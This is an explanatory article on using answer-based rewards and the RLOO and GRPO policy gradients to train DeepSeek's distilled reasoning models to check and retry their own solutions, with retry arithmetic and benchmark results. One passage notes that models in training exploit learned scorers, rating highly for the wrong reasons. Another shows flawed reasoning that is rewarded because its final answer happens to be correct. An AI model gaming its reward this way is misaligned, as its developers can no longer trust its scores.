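# Training distilled reasoning models to check and retry their own solutions with answer-based rewards

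## Distilled reasoning models, checkable answers and what self-checking means

A distilled reasoning model is a small language model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, its teacher. The teacher solves many problems and writes out its work at length, and the small model, the student, trains on that text. The full text that a model writes on a problem, up to its final answer, is its trace. Distilled models' traces often contain passages where the model rechecks a calculation and sometimes changes course. Researchers have tried to improve that habit with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and a score for each attempt determines which kinds become more likely. In mathematics, the score usually comes from comparing the final answer with an answer key. This signal is crude, and it is not obvious that it can teach a small model to judge its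 own solutions and try again when they are wrong.

### How DeepSeek made its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, and six much smaller student models, and described them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the students have 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion. To make the students, DeepSeek took existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families and trained each for two to three passes over about 800,000 curated samples.

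Roughly 600,000 of those samples contain reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. The mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek generated the reasoning samples with an intermediate version of R1, drawing several responses to each problem and keeping only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 samples cover writing, factual questions and similar tasks. DeepSeek trained the student only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the student gives to each next token in the sample text.

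Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning from scratch at the same size. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32B Qwen base model, which then scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The 32B student, trained only by imitation, scored 72.6%. Distillation can also work with far fewer samples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32B model trained on just 920 R1 traces solved 82.7% of the same competition's problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 71.3% for the best of three models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

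The students write "wait, let me check" because the phrase is common in the text they were trained on. In one sample that DeepSeek published, the trace reaches a compact formula for a minimum and continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." It then reviews the steps in a numbered list, keeps the formula, and ends by substituting the answer, 12, back into it to confirm that the result is a whole number. SFT treats these sentences like any others, so a student learns that a recheck tends to follow a suspiciously neat result in the same way as it learns the algebra.

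The teacher, R1, picked up self-checking from two sources. The first was R1-Zero, a precursor trained with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, which used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often late in training as at the start. The second was a set of several thousand traces that DeepSeek had people and models rewrite in a more readable style for R1 to start from, with a preference for traces that included reflection and verification. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model as defining the problem, working towards a first solution, then reopening or re-verifying that solution several times, often repeating earlier reasoning. The paper calls this rumination.

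Imitation gives the student no signal about whether a recheck was useful. DeepSeek kept only correct responses, so the rechecks in the reasoning samples all appear in correct solutions, even the rechecks that contributed nothing. A student can learn the wording of a check without learning to find errors, and SFT on such text does not directly distinguish the two.

DeepSeek trained the students with SFT only. Its paper says that reinforcement learning could substantially improve them and leaves that work to the research community, which took it up quickly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists seven models made by applying reinforcement learning to the 1.5B student alone. Stronger small models have appeared since, and the students now serve mainly as a research testbed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen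 and colleagues, 2026) still includes the family in its experiments and describes several later models that other groups built by training or merging the students further. The students have some practical advantages for experiments on self-checking: their weights are public, the smallest takes little compute to train, they already write out checks of their work, and they have had no reinforcement learning of their own that could confuse a before-and-after comparison.

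### The answer reward

An answer reward is a score that a rule assigns by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct one. To train R1 itself, DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations. The model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box. A program extracted the answer, compared it with the reference, and gave a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

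Each sampled response to a training problem, called a rollout, gets one such score, and the training algorithm compares it with a baseline to decide whether to make that response more or less likely. DeepSeek preferred a fixed rule to a learned scoring model because a model in training tends to find outputs that a learned scorer rates highly for the wrong reasons. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls rule-based scoring the dominant recipe for training mathematical reasoning, though the rules sometimes reject correct answers.

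The rule scores only the final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways a flawed derivation can still reach the correct answer. In one example, the model computes x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct. In others, the correct value appears after some confused steps without any derivation, which is the "miracle step" of the title. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from physics, a multiple-choice question about two pairs of magnets. The model mistakes a repelling pair for an attracting one but still picks the correct option. All of these responses would score 1, and training would make the reasoning behind them more likely.

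An answer-based reward scores only the final answer, so it affects checking only when a check changes that answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12. One rollout gets 12 and stops. Another gets 15, finds the mistake and corrects it to 12. A third gets 12 at once and rechecks it five times. All three score 1. A fourth gets 12, changes it to 15 after a mistaken recheck, and scores 0, the same as a rollout that never reached 12. The reward therefore encourages checks that correct a wrong answer and discourages checks that replace a right one. It gives no signal about checks that leave the answer unchanged, which are common.

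### Three forms of self-checking

Papers in this area use "self-verification", "reflection" and "self-correction" loosely, for at least three different things.

Distilled students do **rechecking inside one trace** from the start. The model produces a candidate answer, keeps writing, and may revise the answer before committing to it. The text has no formal marker between the attempt and the check, so researchers must find the checks before they can study them. *First Try Matters* (2025) did this and found that most reflections leave the candidate answer unchanged, even though SFT on traces with more reflections raises both accuracy and length.

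**A separate verdict** is a model's judgment of whether a finished solution, its own or another model's, is correct or incorrect. Verdicts are as easy to score as answers, because the answer key shows whether the solution is correct and therefore whether the verdict is too. *SkillFactory* (2025) uses this to build training data. It asks a model to criticise its own solutions and put a verdict between special tags, samples four critiques per solution, and keeps only those whose verdict agrees with the key.

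Two rates describe how good the verdicts are. Error recall is the share of wrong solutions that the verdict marks as wrong, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it marks as wrong. Verdict accuracy alone can fail to show that a checker is useless. If 60% of a model's solutions are correct, a checker that approves everything has 60% accuracy but zero error recall.

In a **solve, verify and retry loop**, the model writes a solution and judges whether it is correct. If it judges the solution incorrect, it tries again, until it accepts a solution or reaches a limit. The loop can run over separate calls to the model or inside one long output. *SkillFactory* teaches the second kind with example texts that contain attempts and critiques, joined by transition phrases, and always end in a correct solution.

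The forms overlap in practice, since a distilled model asked for a verdict will usually recheck its work before giving one. The distinction still matters for training because a reward can only attach to an event that a program can locate. A program can reward a tagged verdict separately, but to reward a "wait" in the middle of a trace, it would also need some way to decide what the "wait" achieved.

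### The benchmarks

Most experiments on these models measure accuracy on the same few test sets. MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty, and good small models now solve nearly all of them. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder, and each year's edition has 30 problems with whole-number answers. AMC problems come from the easier contests that qualify students for AIME, and the usual test set has 40 problems from 2023. OlympiadBench contains problems at the level of mathematical olympiads.

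The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled solution is correct. Researchers estimate it by averaging over many samples, and DeepSeek used 64 for each AIME problem. It also reported majority-vote accuracy, which counts the most common answer among the 64 as the model's answer.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | MATH500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
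| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 |

The two AIME columns differ widely, especially for the small students. Voting raises the 7B model's score by 28 points without the model judging its own work. Voting is therefore the obvious alternative to checking and retrying, since both use extra computation on the same problem.

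AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a two-point gain is less than one problem. Each problem in the AMC set is worth 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with different random seeds and found that single-run pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the variation from sampling, but an AIME score still depends on only 30 problems. When they re-tested the 1.5B models trained with reinforcement learning, the gains over the original student on AIME 2024 fell within the student's own run-to-run variation.

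### The arithmetic of one retry

How good a checker must be for a single retry to help depends on five numbers. Let p be the accuracy of the first attempt, a the false-rejection rate and r the error recall. Let q be the chance that a retry succeeds after a wrong first attempt, and q' the chance that it succeeds after a correct one that the model rejected by mistake. Usually q' is higher than q, because a problem the model has solved once is probably one of the easier ones.

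Take 1,000 problems with p = 0.6, a = 0.1, r = 0.5, q = 0.3 and q' = 0.7. The model gets 600 right at first. It accepts 540 of these and wrongly rejects 60, and the retry recovers 42 of the 60. Of the 400 wrong solutions it catches 200, and the retry fixes 60 of them. The total is 540 + 42 + 60 = 642, so accuracy rises from 60% to 64.2%. In general:

final accuracy = p(1 − a) + p·a·q' + (1 − p)·r·q

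Subtracting p leaves the net gain, (1 − p)·r·q − p·a·(1 − q'). The first term counts wrong answers that the retry fixes and the second counts right answers that it loses. Retrying breaks even when the two are equal:

(1 − p)·r·q = p·a·(1 − q')

In the example, fixes add 6 points and losses subtract 1.8. The checker could reject a third of all correct solutions before the gain disappeared. But whether the same checker helps depends heavily on p, the first-attempt accuracy. With the other four numbers unchanged, retrying stops helping once p reaches 83.3%. At 90% it lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, because there are few errors left to fix and many correct answers to spoil.

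If a retry is equivalent to a fresh sample, no better or worse on average than the first attempt, then p·q' + (1 − p)·q = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)·q = p·(1 − q'). The break-even condition becomes r = a, so retrying helps whenever the model rejects wrong solutions at a higher rate than correct ones. In the worked example, retries are a little worse than fresh samples (they would succeed 54% of the time if the model retried everything), so r must exceed 1.5 times a for retrying to help.

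Even a perfect checker, with a = 0 and r = 1, would only reach 72% here, because the retry fixes just three in ten of the errors it is given. Near the example's values, one extra point of first-attempt accuracy adds 0.82 points to the final score, while one extra point of error recall adds 0.12. An improvement in final accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence of better checking, since a small improvement in plain solving would produce the same gain. These figures don't show whether first-attempt accuracy or error recall is easier to train.

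*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser version of the same sum. Its confidence level is the chance that a correct answer is still correct after the second round, and its critique score is the chance that a wrong answer has become correct. In the notation above these are 1 − a + a·q' and r·q, or 0.97 and 0.15 in the example. The paper measures both in ordinary chat models, none of them distilled reasoning models, by asking each question a second time. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its correct answers than Llama did, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had more correct answers to lose.

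Prompting did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues told the Llama model to look for mistakes, its average critique score over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its confidence level fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised the confidence level and lowered the critique score. The researchers raised both by fine-tuning on examples that start from an initial answer, right or wrong, and end with the correct one. But their two measures cannot show whether a low critique score comes from missed errors or failed retries, which a training method has to treat differently.

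*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this calculation to several rounds. It assumes that the two rates stay constant from one round to the next, which its experiments support. Accuracy then moves towards a fixed level, equal to the critique score divided by the sum of the critique score and the share of correct answers lost per round. In the worked example, this level is 0.15/0.18, or 83.3%, the same accuracy at which a single retry stopped helping. A model that starts above its level gets worse with every round. GPT-4 Turbo's measured rates on GSM8k give a level of about 88%, more than five points below its first-attempt accuracy.

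## How the leave-one-out policy gradient works

An answer reward gives each rollout only a 0 or a 1. A policy gradient turns these scores into parameter updates, which can raise the model's error recall or the success rate of its retries. The leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) is one of the simplest policy gradients used for language models. It samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

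### The REINFORCE gradient

For a problem x, let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the rollout y, and let R(y) be the reward. The expected reward on the problem is a sum over all possible rollouts:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(y)

With rewards of 0 and 1, J is just p, the model's chance of solving the problem. Its gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The reward rule does not depend on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · R(y). Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are far too many possible rollouts. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π to rewrite it:

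∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts that the model samples, so the trainer can draw a few rollouts, multiply each one's ∇log π by its reward, and take the mean. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a step along ∇log π makes every token of that rollout more likely in its context.

Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. Suppose the model already solves a problem nine times in ten. The nine correct rollouts each get a weight of 1, which raises the probability of everything in them, including incidental wording. These incidental effects would cancel over a very large sample, but training runs draw too few rollouts per problem for that to happen. The failed rollout is the informative one, but it gets a weight of 0. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the true gradient unchanged, but the weights would become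 101 and 100, and the noise would be much larger than the effect of the difference between them.

### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and use R(y) − b as the weight, which is then called the advantage. This does not change the gradient on average, provided that b does not depend on the rollout it is subtracted from. The extra term is

Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

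since the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1. If b did depend on y, it could not come out of the sum and the argument would fail.

A good baseline is close to the expected reward. In the example, b = 0.9 gives correct rollouts a weight of +0.1 and the failed rollout a weight of −0.9. The noise grows roughly with the average squared weight, which the baseline reduces from 0.9 to 0.09. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, a baseline of 0.1 reduces it only from 0.1 to 0.09. This estimate assumes that the length of ∇log π is unrelated to the reward, which is a common simplification, as Zeng, Zhou and colleagues note in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025). Finding the exact best baseline would take much more computation.

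The model's true expected reward is unknown, so the trainer has to estimate it. RLOO samples G rollouts for a problem and gives rollout i the mean reward of the other G − 1 as its baseline:

b_i = (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

The samples are independent, so b_i does not depend on rollout i and the gradient stays unbiased. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this estimator to train a network to propose short tours through 20 points, a version of the travelling salesman problem. By drawing several tours per instance, the network reached the same performance with less data. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied the estimator to training language models on human preferences. They trained the models on summarization and dialogue, using rewards from a learned scoring model rather than an answer key.

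A baseline estimated from a few rollouts is noisy. By the same rough guide, using G rollouts makes the average squared weight G/(G − 1) times as large as it would be with a perfect baseline, which is 2 times for two rollouts but only 1.14 times for eight. Zeng and colleagues reduced this noise by mixing the leave-one-out mean with the average reward on other problems in the batch. With four rollouts per question, this raised the pass@1 of two Qwen2.5-Math base models by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms over plain RLOO.

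### A worked example with eight rollouts

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a problem and two are correct. For a correct rollout, one of the other seven is correct, so its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.857. For a wrong rollout, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. The two positive advantages add up to 1.71 and the six negative ones to −1.71. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

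There is a quicker way to get these numbers. Write μ for the mean reward of the whole group, rollout i included. The sum of all rewards is Gμ, and it is also R_i + (G − 1)·b_i. Rearranging gives

R_i − b_i = G/(G − 1) · (R_i − μ)

Here μ is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are +0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying them by 8/7 gives +0.857 and −0.286 again. Subtracting the full group mean breaks the independence condition, but it only shortens every step by the same factor, 7/8 in this case, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that.

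GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1, also starts from R_i − μ, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k correct rollouts out of G, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. In the example it is 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58.

The baseline also removes some errors in the reward. If an answer checker flips 10% of its scores at random, the expected reward becomes 0.1 + 0.8R. Subtracting the baseline cancels the 0.1, and the 0.8 only shortens the average step. Hou (2026) tested this in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, using GRPO on a 1B base model and grade-school word problems. Two runs with 10% of the scores flipped achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from exact scoring. The errors of real checkers are less random. For example, a checker might reject one way of writing a fraction.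 A baseline does not correct such errors, so training would teach the model to avoid that notation.

### Easy problems, hard problems and the standard deviation

The standard deviation differs from problem to problem, so dividing by it matters. The table gives the advantages for a group of eight. The last two columns show the total of the group's positive advantages and how it compares with the total for an evenly split group.

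| Correct rollouts | RLOO: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / wrong | RLOO total, relative to 4 of 8 | GRPO total, relative to 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | +0.86 / −0.29 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 75% | 87% |
| 4 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | +0.29 / −0.86 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 75% | 87% |
| 7 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 44% | 66% |
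| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Under both methods, a group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers has the most influence. GRPO gives relatively more weight to problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If a distilled student solves an easy problem in seven rollouts but gets it wrong in the eighth because of a mistaken recheck, the eighth rollout would get a particularly large negative advantage.

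*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives what GRPO optimizes when it divides by the standard deviation of rewards. RLOO raises the average of p, the success rate on a problem, while GRPO with large groups raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so a small improvement on a very hard or very easy problem counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on a problem with a 50% success rate.

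Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured for Llama-3.1-8B. With large groups, the division raises the share of the total gradient that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, the share rose less in a simulation, from 14.3% to 17.0%. In the same simulation, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it, after the same number of steps. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so progress on one problem could not interfere with another, as it can in a language model.

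In training runs, the division has made little difference. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, compares normalizing within a group, normalizing within a larger batch and not normalizing, and finds no significant difference in accuracy or in the growth of response length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar comparison in which batch-level normalization performed marginally better.

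### Groups without signal

When all G rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the baseline, so every advantage is zero. GRPO would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the result at zero. If a student always fails a problem, it therefore gets no credit for a rollout in which it caught one of its two errors.

A group has no signal when its rollouts all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for G rollouts and a success rate of p. With eight rollouts, this probability is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at 95%. Distilled students start out strong on ordinary competition problems, so an easy training set would waste most of the sampling. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of problems would give Llama-3.1-8B a group without signal at G = 8, and 17% still would at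 G = 64. On 11% of the problems, the model's 64 recorded attempts all succeeded or all failed.

The prompt can determine whether training gets any signal. Hou's 1B base model solved 0.08% of its problems with no examples in the prompt. At that rate, 200 training steps would have yielded about 40 useful groups (those with both correct and incorrect answers) out of 6,400. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of useful groups to about 80%.

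A common response is to filter out the unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system built on GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, in which the trainer draws extra problems and discards unanimous groups until the batch is full. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50% for a 32B base model that was not distilled, a gain of about two and a half problems out of 30, averaged over 32 samples each. The extra sampling had little effect on total training time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports higher final performance from a filter that needs no extra sampling, because it leaves unanimous groups out of the average without replacing them.

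Filtering keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems. A problem that the model never solves can enter training only if something else changes first, such as the model improving on related problems or a larger group happening to include a success. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the answer reward provides no signal, but if the reward has another part, such as a score for the model's verdict, two correct rollouts can still receive different rewards.

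### Clipping and the reference penalty

Practical implementations usually add two restraints on the size of the change. One deals with old samples. Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often split a batch into several consecutive updates, and by the last update the model is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. The correction multiplies the advantage A by the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that sampled it. To keep this ratio from running away, the objective uses

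min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip limits ρ to the given range and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 30% at sampling time. Once updates have raised it to 36%, the ratio is 1.2 and that rollout stops pushing it further. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops when the probability has fallen by a fifth. A rare token hits the limit quickly in absolute terms: a "wait" with a probability of 1% gets no further push above 1.2% until the model samples new rollouts. DAPO widens the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8.

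Clipping matters more when the samples are older. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it took effect less than 5% of the time in their preference training, and removing it slightly improved the results. Hou split each batch into 32 consecutive updates, so the samples became badly out of date. Runs with a clipped ratio finished at 52% to 54% accuracy, about the same as training on fresh samples, while runs without clipping finished at 46% to 49%.

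Some RLOO implementations use one ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a clipped version of this ratio. Clipping is important for long traces because the ratio for a rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 6,000 tokens became 0.1% more likely, the product would be about 400.

The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

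R(y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

On average, this penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss rather than to the reward. If the penalty is part of the reward, an all-correct group no longer has equal rewards, so the update pulls the model back towards the reference. For a distilled student, the reference includes the checking habits it learned by imitation, whether or not they are useful. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because without it, models trained against a learned scorer become less coherent. That argument is weaker here because a fixed rule for comparing answers is harder to exploit than a learned scorer.

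### The cost of PPO's second network

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard method and the source of the clipped ratio, gets its baseline from a second network called a critic. The critic takes the problem and the partial solution and estimates the expected reward from that point. It is trained too, so it needs memory for its own gradients and optimizer state. If it is as large as the main model, it roughly doubles the memory for training. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory during PPO: the model in training, the reference, the critic and a learned reward model. RLOO needs no critic, and an answer key replaces the reward model, which leaves two models, or one if the trainer also drops the reference penalty.

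RLOO needs at least two rollouts per problem to compute its baseline, and usually uses between four and sixteen. These rollouts are long for reasoning models, but the trainer uses each one in the update as well as in the baselines, so they are not overhead in the way the critic is.

Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO clearly better than PPO on their preference tasks. On summaries, for example, GPT-4 preferred the RLOO model's output to the reference text 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two replication projects that favoured PPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero found it stable, and Logic-RL got higher accuracy from it than from GRPO. Neither result is a direct comparison with RLOO.

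### RLOO against GRPO in experiments

The best-controlled comparison of RLOO and GRPO on a reasoning task found small differences, as the algebra predicts. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is not a distilled reasoning model, on GSM8K word problems for 500 steps. They varied the baseline and the number of rollouts per problem, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. Their own mixed baseline did best throughout. The other five baselines, including those of RLOO and GRPO, finished within 1.2 points of each other for each number of rollouts. The main experiments left out the division by the standard deviation, so they are better evidence about baselines than about the division.

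Hou's experiments come closer to testing the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. They include Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops both this division and a correction for length. Without the division, the advantages are the same as RLOO's up to the constant G/(G − 1). Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% in a single run of standard GRPO. Repeat runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so the gap between the two methods is about the size of the noise.

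Xu and Wang found a much larger gap, but their comparison is harder to interpret. They trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, with a calculator available. On 1,024 new puzzles, pass@1 was 56.6% for RLOO, 44.8% for GRPO and 66.0% for DAPO. The GRPO run became unstable after about 30 steps, while the others ran for 100. It also used a reference penalty ten times as strong as the RLOO run's. Xu and Wang attribute the instability to dividing by an unreliable standard deviation in groups with nearly uniform rewards. That is plausible, but DAPO, which filtered out 60.7% of its groups, divides by the same quantity and did best.

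There appears to be no controlled comparison of RLOO and GRPO on a distilled reasoning model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says to expect switching to RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind", and the published numbers support that. The choice between the two is unlikely to explain why one experiment on self-checking succeeds and another fails.

### One advantage for every token

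RLOO and GRPO both apply a single advantage to every token in a rollout, a weakness that matters more for self-checking. Suppose that in one of the two correct rollouts in the worked example, the model catches a sign error, fixes it, and then rechecks an unrelated sum three times. The fix and the three rechecks all get +0.857. In a failed rollout, a sound correction made before the fatal mistake gets the same −0.286 as the mistake. This is the credit-assignment problem, in which the reward indicates whether a rollout succeeded but not which part was responsible.

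Correct rollouts also have the same advantage as each other, so the objective does not depend on how the model divides its probability among them, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out for GRPO.

Over many rollouts, the updates still favour checks that correct wrong answers, and their effects on checks that leave the answer unchanged cancel out. But a single batch contains only a few rollouts per problem, and these rarely share the same text. If the model happens to recheck right answers more often than usual in a batch, the update makes rechecking more likely, so useless checks can become more or less common by chance.

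The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A wrong solution of 8,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the per-token penalty of a wrong solution of 2,000 tokens, so a model that fails after a long series of rechecks is penalized less for each recheck.

PPO's critic could in principle assign credit more finely, because it makes a new estimate at every token. If it estimated the chance of success at 30% before the sign error was fixed and 95% afterwards, the tokens of the fix would start with an advantage of +0.7, and the later rechecks would get only +0.05. This works only if the critic's estimates reflect whether the fix was correct, and judging that is close to the skill the student lacks. Another approach is to reward individual steps, but *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu et al., 2026) notes that scoring them usually requires an additional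 model. Still, *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that step-level supervision produced higher accuracy and shorter outputs than plain GRPO.

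## Rewarding only the final answer: Sky-T1-mini, Skywork-OR1 and 1.5B models

The simplest way to use an answer key is to reward the final answer without scoring the rest of the trace. During 2025, several teams used this method to train DeepSeek's distilled models further, with RLOO or GRPO and budgets from $42 to more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Most of the resulting models solve clearly more competition problems than the ones they started from. The reward does not depend on whether a model rechecks its solution or what verdict it reaches, so any change in how it checks its work is a by-product.

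### Sky-T1-mini: a short run with RLOO

NovaSky, a group at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, released Sky-T1-mini in February 2025, a few weeks after R1. The training procedure, described in *Unlocking the Potential of Reinforcement Learning in Improving Reasoning Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was deliberately simple. The group trained DeepSeek's 7B student with RLOO on problems from public competition collections, using only the answer reward. Each step used 256 problems. For the first 119 steps, which took about 28 hours on eight H100 GPUs, they cut off every trace at 8,000 tokens. They then raised the cutoff to 16,000 tokens for another 29 steps, which took 8.7 hours. The whole run cost about $870 at cloud prices.

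Accuracy rose by 4 points on AIME 2024, 5.6 points on OlympiadBench and 2 points on average over four benchmarks, which also included AMC and MATH500. The first two gains alone would raise the average by 2.4 points, so accuracy on AMC and MATH500 combined must have stayed about level or dropped slightly.

The gain on OlympiadBench is more convincing than the one on AIME. OlympiadBench has 675 problems, so 5.6 points is about 38 more problems solved, although the team generated only one answer to each. On AIME they averaged eight samples per problem, but 4 points is little more than one problem out of 30. Cao and colleagues point out that the run was short and that they did not choose the algorithm or the data carefully. Their result shows that a cheap run with RLOO can improve a heavily distilled model somewhat, but it does not show how large the improvement could be.

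### Sky-T1-7B: alternating imitation and reinforcement

The same team made a second model, Sky-T1-7B, from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of a DeepSeek student. They began with SFT on 5,000 correct traces from QwQ, an open reasoning model released before R1. Then they ran 127 steps of reinforcement learning with PRIME, an algorithm that supplements the answer reward with a learned score for the steps of a solution. Cao and colleagues used the resulting model to generate another 5,000 correct traces, then went back to the base model and trained it on all 10,000. Finally, they ran 59 steps of RLOO with eight rollouts per problem and only the answer reward.

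Compared with the base model, Sky-T1-7B gained 10.4 points on AIME 2024, 33.2 on MATH500, 36.8 on AMC and 32.1 on OlympiadBench. (The team reports an average gain of 21.1 points, but these four numbers average 28.1.) These gains are much larger than Sky-T1-mini's mainly because Sky-T1-mini started from a model already trained on about 800,000 curated samples. Sky-T1-7B's gains include the improvement from two rounds of imitation, so they are weak evidence of how much the last 59 steps helped.

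A side experiment suggests that a model can gain much of what reinforcement learning adds by imitating a model trained that way. The team trained a fresh copy of the base model on only the 5,000 traces from the PRIME-trained model. This copy matched or beat the PRIME-trained model on all four benchmarks and used its data much more efficiently than a copy trained on 5,000 QwQ traces.

In another experiment, the team varied the number of QwQ traces used for SFT before reinforcement learning, testing 30,000, 60,000 and 120,000. With SFT alone, accuracy stopped improving after 60,000 traces. When RLOO followed SFT, accuracy kept improving up to 120,000. This is encouraging for distilled models because it means that reinforcement learning can still improve a model after extensive imitation.

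### Skywork-OR1: longer runs at 7B and 32B

Sky-T1-mini was trained for 148 steps. The Chinese company Skywork AI trained the same 7B student for 1,320 steps and the 32B student for 1,000. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a version of GRPO that keeps the division by the standard deviation but weights every token equally, so that long wrong solutions do not get a smaller penalty per token than short ones. They trained on mathematics and programming problems, using test cases instead of an answer key for programming.

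The team filtered the problems separately for each student. They sampled 16 solutions from the student to each mathematics problem and removed the problems it always or never solved. The 7B student always solved 32.4% of the problems and never solved 21.4%, which left 46.2%. For the 32B student, 37.3% remained. During training, the team also dropped groups of solutions that were all correct or all incorrect from each batch, and at the start of each new stage they removed the problems that the model now solved every time.

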